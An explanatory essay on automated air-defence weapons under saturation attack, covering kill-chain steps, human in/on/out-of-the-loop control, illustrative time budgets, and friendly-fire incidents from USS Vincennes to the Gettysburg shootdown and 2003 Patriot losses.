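# Automated weapons under saturation attack and the question of fully automatic engagement

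## How a weapon engagement works and what a saturation attack changes

Air defence means stopping aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets, and parts of it have been automatic for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It can detect a fast incoming object and fire at it without human approval.

A saturation attack is meant to overwhelm such defences with more threats at once than they have the time, sensors, weapons or attention to handle. Soviet planners prepared attacks of this kind against NATO's ships throughout the Cold War. The attacker can use missiles that are much cheaper than near-perfect ones, because three missiles that each get through half the time have an 87.5 percent chance of scoring at least one hit when fired together (if the chances are independent). Cheap drones have since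 made the tactic available to much smaller powers.

Some planners conclude that engagements will have to run without people. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a symposium in August 2025 that he wants to "positively ID the threat, and then have the system auto-select the right interceptor". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) opens with the reporter's paraphrase, in which the defences take out drones and missiles without involving a human at all. This goes further than the general's quoted words, because a machine can pick the interceptor while a person still decides whether to launch it. Following a single missile through an engagement shows how much that difference matters.

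### One missile, seven steps

Military engineers use the term kill chain, or engagement chain, for the steps from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) divides the work into three parts: detect, control and engage. A finer division has seven steps: detect, track, identify, decide, assign a weapon, fire and assess. One example of a threat is the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile that flies about 3 metres above the waves at nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

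Detection is almost entirely automated. A radar sends out pulses, and software separates the missile's faint echo from the clutter reflected by the sea and the coast. Operators don't find sea-skimming missiles by watching raw echoes, but they can help beforehand by pointing the sensors in the direction from which intelligence suggests an attack will come.

Software also does the tracking, joining successive echoes into a path with a position, speed and heading. Ousborne expected improved radars to cut the time for forming a track from several seconds to less than one, far faster than any human plotter could form one.

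A person can contribute most during identification. The computer can compare the track's speed, altitude, heading and radar emissions with stored criteria. Ousborne also described a technique that recognises a type of target from how it modulates the returning radar signal. But he was writing about coastal waters full of airliners and merchant ships, where hostile, neutral and friendly tracks can look much alike, and much of the information that distinguishes them is not in the track. A person may know that an airliner took off late, or that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning with a dead radio.

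The next step is deciding whether to engage. Once a target is correctly identified as an Exocet 20 kilometres away and closing, the officer has little to weigh. The decision is harder for an aircraft. If its radar switches from searching to tracking one ship, it may be about to launch, and the officer has to judge whether that amounts to hostile intent under the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may shoot). The officer can also choose a milder response. Ousborne pointed out that a ship can launch decoys on mere suspicion without escalating the conflict, whereas firing a missile is "essentially irrevocable".

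The computer next calculates which weapon should fire at which threat to minimize expected damage, a step called weapon-target assignment. This is trivial with one missile. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a simple rule: if two weapons can reach the missile, the one with the shorter range fires. A person might overrule the computer at this step to save scarce interceptors for later.

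Firing includes guiding the interceptor to the target. Many naval interceptors home on radar energy that the ship bounces off the incoming missile, so the ship must keep a beam on that missile during the last seconds of the interceptor's flight. Each beam is a fire-control channel, and many of the frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships that Ousborne discussed had few of them. A person can hold fire until the launch but can contribute little after it.

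The last step in an engagement is assessing whether the interceptor hit. Smith assumed a practice called shoot-look-shoot, in which the ship fires, checks the result, and fires again if the missile is still coming, with ten seconds of reaction time between consecutive shots. A person can help interpret an ambiguous radar picture, in which debris and a damaged missile may look alike, but checking uses up time needed for the next shot.

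Machines already carry out most of the steps in a weapon engagement, and nobody seriously proposes returning tracking to human operators. The debate is about identification and the decision to engage.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire at a target until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires, and no one can intervene before it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

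An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, separates three things people mean by autonomy: the human's relation to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. These vary independently. A landmine needs neither a human operator nor a computer to go off, while a sophisticated image-recognition program may wait for a soldier to press a button. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the broad definition used by the Pentagon and the Red Cross covers landmines and missile interceptors that have been around for decades.

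A weapon's classification can also change during its use. According to Breaking Defense, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, reminded an audience in 2021 that Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile, has an automatic firing mode that its crew can select. The same battery can therefore have a person in the loop at one time and on the loop at another, with no change of hardware. Lundgren and Wood describe an armed drone that its overseers send out only to observe, then switch mid-flight to a mode that also allows it to strike. To judge how autonomous Patriot was in an engagement, one has to know which mode the crew had chosen and what they could still do after choosing it.

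The line between on and out of the loop is the blurriest. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Scharre and Horowitz, set out the categories for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Popular Science's summary, *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, the on-the-loop class exists for defensive weapons that must fire faster than a human can react, and the human "can stop future firing". But if the weapon fires before anyone can react, the supervisor can prevent a second mistake but not the first. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), raises the same problem with a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its zone. The entry does not count the gun as supervised, even though its commander can switch it off. It puts Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome in the same class because a person's ability to monitor and react falls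 so far short of the machine's.

How much control a veto gives a supervisor depends on how many seconds are available and how many targets the supervisor must judge in that time. A supervisor with five minutes and a working switch has real control, but would have none with the same equipment and only half a second.

A commander can also control a weapon before any missile is in the air, by deciding which kinds of target the system may engage, where, and for how long. Ousborne recommended this advance authorisation, advising operators to manage the ship's weapons through "preestablished doctrine" and not try to react to each threat in real time. Someone who works this way decides about a class of targets and leaves the machine to determine whether an object that later fits the description really belongs to that class.

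### A time budget

The following numbers are an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic. They do not describe any particular ship.

Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. Smith gives the distance as

*R* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

with *R* in kilometres and the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. An antenna 16 metres up and a missile at 4 metres give 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that in about 82 seconds. (Smith's own figures for an Exocet and a 17-metre mast come out close to this: a horizon of 24.1 kilometres and about 79 seconds.)

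Of the 82 seconds, 35 go to forming a track, the interceptor's flight, and a margin so that the interception happens a few kilometres away. Ousborne warned that debris from a very close interception can still damage the ship. The crew has the other 47 seconds for decisions. If a person needs 10 seconds to look at each target and approve it, the crew can approve four, one after another.

Ousborne reported in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already promoting missiles whose thrust or route the attacker could adjust so that they arrived almost simultaneously. If eight missiles arrive together, a person who must approve every shot gets through four of them, and the ship never fires at the rest. If the same person is instead on the loop, with the weapon firing unless told otherwise, the ship can engage all eight, but the supervisor has about 6 seconds to spot a mistake in each case.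 When time runs out before the person has checked a target, the ship therefore holds fire if approval is required but fires if the person only has a veto.

Other threats give very different budgets. The table keeps the same 35-second deduction and the same 10 seconds per approval.

| Threat | Detected at | Time to arrival | Time left for decisions | Approvals, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | 25 km | 82 s | 47 s | 4 |
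| Missile at 1,000 m/s | 25 km | 25 s | none | 0 |
| Drone at 50 m/s | 25 km | 495 s | 460 s | about 45 |
| Small drone at 50 m/s | 8 km | 160 s | 125 s | 12 |

The 35 seconds are not fixed, because an interceptor that meets its target closer to the ship has less far to fly. Even so, Smith's data imply that the Sunburn, a Russian missile that flies at three times the speed of sound, takes only about 24 seconds to get from the horizon to the ship. The defence system's reaction time uses up much of that. A hypothetical air defence system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) needs 8 seconds, and an example in Boord and Hoffman's textbook, *Missile Defense Problem*, uses 10. According to the textbook, a missile at the speed of sound comes 3.4 kilometres closer in those ten seconds, and one at three times that speed comes more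 than 10 kilometres closer. If a commander then took ten seconds to approve an engagement against a Sunburn that had appeared at the horizon, most of the remaining time would be gone, so a commander who wants any say has to have it beforehand.

Against drones flying at 50 metres per second, however, one person has time for forty-five approvals. Murray's example in 2021 was a swarm of a hundred or more, and he asked whether a human could make "100 individual engagement decisions". On these figures one person couldn't, but three could if they had separate displays and a sensible way of dividing up the targets.

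Speed and number are therefore different pressures. Extra staff help with number, at least until supervisors start getting in each other's way, but they don't help with speed, because a second officer does not shorten the ten seconds the first one needs. An attacker can also make a slow threat urgent by delaying detection, which is why Murray's imagined swarm flies low and jams the sensors. Small size also delays detection. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of a target's radar cross-section (roughly, how large it looks to radar), so a radar that picks up a one-square-metre target at 25 kilometres picks up one a hundredth of that size at about 8. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which the number of possible approvals falls from 45 to 12.

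The defender can also gain time. Raising the antenna from 16 metres to 32 extends the horizon by nearly 7 kilometres and adds about 23 seconds against the slower missile. That leaves 70 seconds for decisions, enough for seven approvals instead of four. A radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres would have a horizon of about 300 kilometres for the same missile, but the ship would still need a way to guide interceptors to a target beyond its own radar's reach.

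Officers don't have to approve targets one at a time. The Pentagon's category for human-in-the-loop weapons, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, covers "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. An officer who sees eight tracks on one bearing, all at an altitude of 4 metres and moving at 300 metres per second, might approve them all in ten seconds. Approval then easily keeps pace with the raid, but the officer examines each track less closely and could miss a friendly helicopter in the cluster.

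Keeping a person in the decision adds a delay that may leave the ship without time for a second shot. Smith multiplies three probabilities for each shot: that the ship detects the missile, that the interceptor engages it successfully, and that a hit destroys it. If detection is certain and the other two probabilities are 0.95, the best values he assumes, one shot succeeds about 90 percent of the time. About one missile in ten survives a single shot, and fewer than one in a hundred survive two. Against a raid of eight, a ship with one shot at each missile stops them all 44 percent of the time, and a ship with two shots at each stops them all 93 percent of the time. The probabilities are assumptions, and real shots at the same raid are unlikely to be independent, so only the size of the gap is meaningful. In this illustration, an approval takes ten seconds, the same interval Smith allows between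 shots, so a crew that uses that time to check the target may lose its second shot.

Automation can help only so much, however. A ship with four fire-control channels is saturated when eight missiles arrive within the same few seconds, even if its decisions take no time at all. Faster decisions let it start earlier and reuse a channel sooner, but they do not add a channel or refill an empty launcher. Smith compared two missiles that a ship's long-range radar can follow from launch, so that the horizon plays no part. His ship had six opportunities to shoot at a missile flying at 0.9 times the speed of sound, but only three at one flying at 2.5 times the speed of sound. His model includes no time for an officer to deliberate, so deliberation does not account for the difference.

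### Three claims inside one expectation

The expectation that saturation attacks will push people out of the engagement combines three claims: that every step of the chain becomes automatic, that the supervisor's veto becomes unusable, and that automatic fire spreads from the defence of a ship or a base to wider areas, to human targets and to attack. Speakers often make these claims together, but each could be true without the others.

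Claims of full automation are the easiest to overstate, because so much of the chain is already automatic. Reports that software has tracked a hundred drones, or matched interceptors to them, are weak evidence of full automation. Stronger evidence would be a weapon in actual use for which no person decides on the individual target at any step, including identification and the decision to fire, although people would still have switched it on and set its rules. Defenders can run short of things other than time, so even then it would remain to be shown whether slow human decisions were the problem that automation solved.

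The claim about the veto concerns people who are still at their posts. Murray said that "humans just can't keep up with the speed of engagement", according to Inside Defense, though he confined the remark to what he called "nuanced cases". On the illustration's figures, he is plainly right about a Sunburn missile and probably wrong about a few dozen slow drones detected early. Breaking Defense's report on the same speech also raised the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Soldiers who click "okay" to every recommendation are nominally in the loop but contribute nothing to the decision. A veto can fail in the same way even when there is plenty of time, if the supervisor can check the machine only against its own picture of the situation.

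The claim about spread raises the hardest moral questions and has the weakest connection to the arithmetic above. Phalanx usually operates over open water, where, as Defense One noted, a mistaken burst is unlikely to hit bystanders. On land, a mistake could hit towns below or friendly aircraft overhead. Murray suggested that machines might fire on unmanned targets by themselves, but that a human must be involved in any decision to use lethal force against another human. This boundary is sensible, but it depends on correct identification, because a computer that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile will fire on people without any human having decided to.

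The case for speed is different in attack than in missile defence. In the Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2020, Murray said, software found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery in tens of seconds, where the older process took tens of minutes, and a person approved each order before it reached the guns. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. A ship's crew has 82 seconds because somebody else fired the missile, but an attacker usually picks the moment and can often wait ten seconds for an answer. Targets that move or hide may be a reason to hurry, but anyone who wants automatic fire in attack has to argue for it on those grounds, not on the time limit a ship's crew faces.

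## Warships: automatic defence from Phalanx to the Red Sea

In October 1967 Egyptian boats off Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with a few Soviet-made Styx missiles. By then the Soviet navy was fitting larger missiles to bombers, submarines and cruisers for its planned saturation attacks on American carriers. American escorts had little defence against such attacks because each typically had only two to four fire-control channels for guiding interceptors, and each channel was tied to one target from launch to impact.

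By the late 1960s the US Navy had concluded that its ships' defences reacted too slowly, lacked firepower and did not work reliably in all conditions. Of these problems, only the slow reactions had much to do with people. The Phalanx gun and Aegis both came out of this period. Aegis defends a group of ships at long range and, like Phalanx, can fire without anyone approving the target.

### How Phalanx picks a target

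A Phalanx mount holds two radar antennas, a computer and a six-barrelled gun. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after a hit disables the main combat system.

The search antenna measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of each nearby contact. The computer checks whether the contact is approaching, whether it is heading straight for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. When a contact passes these tests, the mount swings towards it. At about 8 kilometres, the tracking antenna takes over and follows it far more precisely, covering a much smaller patch of sky. At about 2 kilometres, the computer either opens fire or recommends fire to an operator, depending on the crew's chosen setting. The gun fires 75 rounds a second. The radar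 tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim until they meet. The system then checks for a kill and resumes searching.

None of these tests checks whether an aircraft is friendly. Warships normally check this with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but Phalanx doesn't use it. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can therefore pass the same tests as an Exocet. The jet's main protection is the crew's judgement about when to put the gun on automatic.

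A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 20 seconds to get from 8 kilometres away to 2, and under 7 more to reach the ship. A supervisor who was already watching could stop a mistaken engagement in that time. At 1,000 metres per second, the same distances take 6 seconds and 2 seconds, and the supervisor's veto is almost useless.

Decision speed is hardly a problem for Phalanx, but a saturation attack would still overwhelm it quickly. It engages one target at a time, so if two missiles arrive a couple of seconds apart, it may stop only one. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

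The current version of Phalanx, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. The operator can use it to identify a target by eye. The Navy gave the operator a larger role against these newer targets because they were slower and easier to confuse with harmless traffic.

### Aegis and the rules a crew loads

Aegis links a radar, computers and the ship's long-range missiles. Its SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically and can track well over a hundred targets at ranges beyond 190 kilometres. The radar also sends course corrections to interceptors in flight, so each one needs a fire-control channel only in its last seconds, and the computer can assign one channel to several interceptions in turn. This large improvement on older ships came from automatic scheduling, which is separate from the decision to fire.

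The share of that decision left to the ship's computers depends on what the crew has loaded beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' combat-system manuals, requires the manuals to set out what a system can do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. It also covers a function for entering doctrine by hand, where doctrine means a set of conditions and the response that goes with them, to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". The specification applies to warships in general, but Aegis works along these lines.

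Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes four settings for Aegis. In the manual and semi-automatic settings, people direct the engagement, with more help from the computer in the semi-automatic one. Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor) automates more of the preparation, but a person must still fire. In Auto-Special, the ship launches at anything that meets the loaded conditions unless someone stops it. A separate switch blocks all firing, whatever conditions are loaded.

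Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, the system might engage any contact that has not answered IFF, is within 40 kilometres, flies below 100 metres and closes at more than 250 metres per second. A crew could limit the rule to the direction from which it expects an attack. An Exocet meets all four conditions. An airliner at 4,000 metres would not be engaged, even with a dead transponder, because it is too high. This is the advance authorisation that Ousborne recommended, and its quality depends on how well the officers who wrote the rule foresaw the contacts the ship would encounter.

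### Stark and Vincennes

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The United States was neutral in the war between Iran and Iraq, and Iraqi jets flew over the Gulf regularly. The Stark's crew had followed the Mirage on radar for several minutes but did not expect an attack. They had left Phalanx on standby and had not armed the decoy launchers. Both missiles struck the port side near the bridge, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21.

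The Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. In automatic mode it might have saved the ship, but frigates of Stark's class carried the gun on the hangar roof near the stern, where the superstructure blocked its fire forward. The officers had minutes, and one aircraft to watch, and could have readied the gun and the decoys as a precaution. The Navy's investigators blamed the captain and his watch officers.

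Fourteen months later a crew in the same waters made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

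Aegis recorded the main facts correctly. Its data, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators later reviewed, showed the airliner climbing steadily at an ordinary speed and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably left his IFF query set on the airfield, so that it picked up another aircraft on the ground. Others wrongly called out that the contact was descending and speeding up. The captain heard these reports in the middle of a gunfight, got no answer to the ship's radio warnings, and authorised the launch, which did not start automatically.

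Fogarty's team attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew fitting the data to the attack they expected. The displays made the mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude, so anyone checking whether a contact was climbing had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Later analysts proposed that a change of track number also contributed. Aegis had given the airliner a new number during the engagement, and the old one had passed to another aircraft. When the captain asked about the number he remembered, he may have received the altitude of a distant plane that really was descending. Aboard the nearby frigate USS Sides, Commander David Carlson had followed the same airliner and judged it no threat.

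Vincennes is the naval case that most supports taking the decision away from people. Under the invented rule above, the ship would not have fired on a climbing airliner. This support is limited, though, because people also write the rules. Officers expecting F-14s might well have loaded a rule that covered them, and an airliner climbing towards the ship from a military airfield has much in common with an F-14.

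Neither disaster involved saturation. Stark faced two missiles from one aircraft, and Vincennes, though also fighting gunboats, fired at a single air contact. Both crews had minutes to act, which is more time than a crew can expect after detecting a sea-skimming missile.

### Missouri, Yūgiri and other Phalanx accidents

In the Phalanx accidents, automatic equipment did pick the wrong object. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi coastal battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallised strips that produce false radar echoes. The frigate USS Jarrett, about 3.5 to 5.5 kilometres away, had its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode. The gun locked on to Missouri's chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds struck the battleship without hurting anyone. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester dealt with the attack using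 its Sea Dart missiles.

The gun wrongly targeted a friendly ship's decoy, and the crew contributed to the accident by leaving it on automatic with a battleship close by. Phalanx is effective against missiles only out to about 1.5 kilometres, but its bullets travel more than 5 kilometres, so a mistake can do harm over a much larger area than the gun defends.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising gunnery in the Pacific, west of Hawaii, with a US Navy A-6 Intruder towing the target. The ship's Phalanx either locked on to the aircraft or acquired the target and then tracked up the tow cable, and it shot the Intruder down. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left Phalanx's engagement zone. There was a person in the loop, but the gun he released hit something he had not intended.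 To approve the shot properly, he needed to know which object the antenna was tracking.

During an exercise off the US East Coast in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then engaged it again as the wreck fell towards the sea. The wreck was no longer a danger, but it was still moving towards the ship. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing one officer and injuring a petty officer. An onlooker could have seen that the drone was now harmless, but probably not in time to stop the gun, since a burst of a hundred rounds takes about 1.3 seconds.

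A veto during the burst would therefore have done little good in any of these cases. Intervention would have been more useful earlier, when somebody chose the mode, cleared the line of fire or gave the order to shoot. Two of the three accidents happened in exercises, when no attack was forcing people to decide quickly.

### The Red Sea from late 2023

Attacks on Red Sea shipping by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, gave naval air defence its longest test in decades. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists the threats to one carrier group as ballistic missiles, anti-ship missiles and one-way attack drones. Only the slow drones left a crew minutes to decide. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire at times left sailors just seconds.

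The Red Sea attacks were much smaller than those Aegis was designed to meet in the Cold War. In October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles, by the Navy's count, over about ten hours. One of the largest attacks came on 9 January 2024, when US Central Command reported that four destroyers and a carrier's jets had shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. That is about five threats per destroyer, even if the jets shot down none of them. Such a raid still strains a crew, especially at night and after weeks of similar attacks.

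On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, the first time a Phalanx had downed a Houthi missile. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers that distance in about five seconds. The usual accounts give the distance and the result, but not whether the gun fired automatically or with an operator's approval. An operator could have approved firing some seconds earlier, so the short time remaining does not show that the gun fired automatically.

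A month later the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone. The German defence ministry said the crew had asked partners in the area about the drone and nobody had claimed it. Business Insider reports that the missiles failed to reach the drone because of a technical malfunction in the ship's radar system. A Reaper is slow, so speed can't have been the main reason officers misidentified it. Another country's forces had the information needed to identify the drone, but that information did not reach the ship.

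### The Gettysburg investigation

The best-documented mistake of the campaign is the cruiser USS Gettysburg's attack on two American jets. The ship was responsible for air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's group. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews had expected. Hours later, two F/A-18 Super Hornets that had been refuelling other aircraft were coming in to land.

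In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the sequence from the Navy's redacted report. At 23:23 Greenwich time Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, which the officer in charge of anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the captain dealt with. At 23:24 the ship's crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. About 40 seconds later they fired at the second. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The pilot of the second jet lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind him. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

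Much of the ship's identification equipment was unreliable. Shukla counts an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the preceding week, and five failures and resets in the last five hours, which nobody reported up the chain of command. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The group therefore created some of the time pressure itself, because the cruiser was not using its full radar until shortly before it fired.

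A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The watchstanders on duty did not know that their IFF set was failing, so the silence from the two jets appeared to be stronger evidence of a threat than it was. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an unidentified track is hostile, and hostile missiles never answer IFF. If friendly aircraft fail to answer only 1 percent of the time, silence raises that chance to about 92 percent. If they fail to answer half the time because the ship's equipment keeps dropping out, silence raises it to only 18 percent. An officer who knew about the failures would have had good reason to wait and ask.

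Gaps in training and planning had made it harder for the crew to notice that something was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to err), and a lack of cohesion across the group. That summary does not mention the equipment, so it is a poor guide to the full report. TWZ reports that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Air wing staff could not recall anyone from the ship's air-defence staff attending the strike rehearsal, and the cruiser had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which did not include the plan for the defensive fighters. People aboard believed that all friendly aircraft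 had already landed.

The investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him, calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They also accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options, and that his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. This division of blame seems fair. With working IFF the ship would probably have recognised the jets, and even with the IFF broken, someone in a crew that knew about the fault or the flight plan would have had grounds to object.

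The group's safeguard above the ship also failed. Its commanders used "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts on his own judgement unless a superior countermands him. This resembles having a human on the loop, with a ship's crew in place of the machine. Air Force Times reports that the officer on watch for the group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although a call of "Stop shooting at us" had come over the radio. The second missile left some 40 seconds after the first, so even a supervisor who took only one minute to understand what was happening would have been too late to stop it.

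### Whether crews used the automatic modes

The evidence from Gettysburg points to a human decision. Three people handled the tracks, one of them announced the engagement by voice, and the ship held fire on a third aircraft that it had already targeted. Neither the Navy's summary nor the accounts by TWZ, Air Force Times and Shukla mention an automatic mode. The Navy blacked out parts of the report before releasing it, so the omission proves little by itself, but investigators who suspected automatic fire would be unlikely to focus their conclusions on the captain's judgement.

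The evidence is thinner for the rest of the campaign. Navies seldom publish which doctrine a ship had active or how its Phalanx was set, because an attacker could use the information. Crews may have run automatic modes during the heaviest raids, or kept them ready only for ballistic missiles. The Houthis had not hit a US warship by the time the Truman left the region in May 2025. That record is consistent with people approving every shot, with automatic fire at the dangerous moments, and with any mixture of the two, so it does not prove that ships needed full automation or that they managed without it.

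Under the invented rule described earlier, an automatic mode would not have fired on either jet in the Gettysburg incident. By Shukla's account, the first was flying at an altitude of about 600 metres and a speed of 300 knots, roughly half that of an Exocet, and the second was higher still. But the automatic mode would also have failed to engage a drone flying at 50 metres per second or a ballistic missile falling from a great height, and the Houthis were firing both. If the crew had widened the speed and altitude limits to include these threats, they would have had to rely on IFF, which was not working that night, to avoid firing on friendly jets.

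## Patriot in 2003: supervised automation and friendly fire

Aboard Gettysburg, people chose to fire, and the ship's automatic modes seem to have played no part. The US Army's Patriot batteries in Iraq are a better test of supervised automation. Software classified the targets, the crews had learned to trust it, and at least one launcher fired when the officer in charge had only meant to get ready. Between 23 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In the same period, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

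A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. A person is in the loop in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with air defence, accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complicated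 for a person to direct step by step.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the aircraft at about 5,500 metres and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

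The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

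The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too.

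The crew also had little information beyond the display. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought more information about the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board considered this crew fully trained, though more in generic threats than in false alarms. FlightGlobal, however, calls the crew newly trained, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old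 second lieutenant.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its isolation, and its IFF procedures. The British account is more useful because transponders sometimes fail, and if a battery fires at anything that descends towards it without answering IFF, friendly aircraft are safe from it only when every transponder works.

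### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at what he took for an Iraqi air defence site, but it was a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says it hit a radar. The battery had not fired, so automatic engagement was not to blame, but its radar had tracked a friendly aircraft by mistake. According to Ding, this happened so often that pilots were afraid to fly in airspace covered by Patriots. The pilot could have asked a controller whether any friendly battery was below him, but he would have risked being shot down while he waited for the answer.

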